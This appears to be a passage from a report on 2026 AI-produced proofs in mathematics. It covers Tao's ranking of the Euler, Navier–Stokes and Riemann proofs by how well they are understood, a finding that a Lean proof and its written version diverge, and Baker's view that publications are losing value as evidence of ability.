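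The 2026 results differ widely in how much understanding their proofs give readers. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three proofs released on 20 November by how far people had "digested" them. The Euler proof is readable. The Navier–Stokes paper still needs to be written up properly, but it has a clear strategy, which is to compute an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales and then prove that an exact solution lies nearby. The Riemann proof ranks last because it exists only in Lean. Tao was able to publish a readable explanation of the Jacobian conjecture result one day after its announcement, which helps to show how much understanding depends on an argument's length.

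Lean can verify a theorem even when the accompanying written proof contains a mistake. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one.

Five days before OpenAI announced that result, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He noted that engineers already simulate fluids well, so the answer itself would hardly change their work. Mathematicians valued the problem largely for the ideas they expected to develop while solving it. That October, in *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026), Tao proposed using AI on arguments about Siegel zeros to improve people's understanding of them.

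Universities and journals face a related difficulty because they have long treated publications as evidence of ability. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, observes that publications are rapidly becoming less reliable as evidence of ability. A correct theorem used to be good evidence that its author understood the subject, because it was hardly possible to produce one otherwise. Alpöge intends to learn the argument he published and write it up properly, and he expects much shorter versions to follow.
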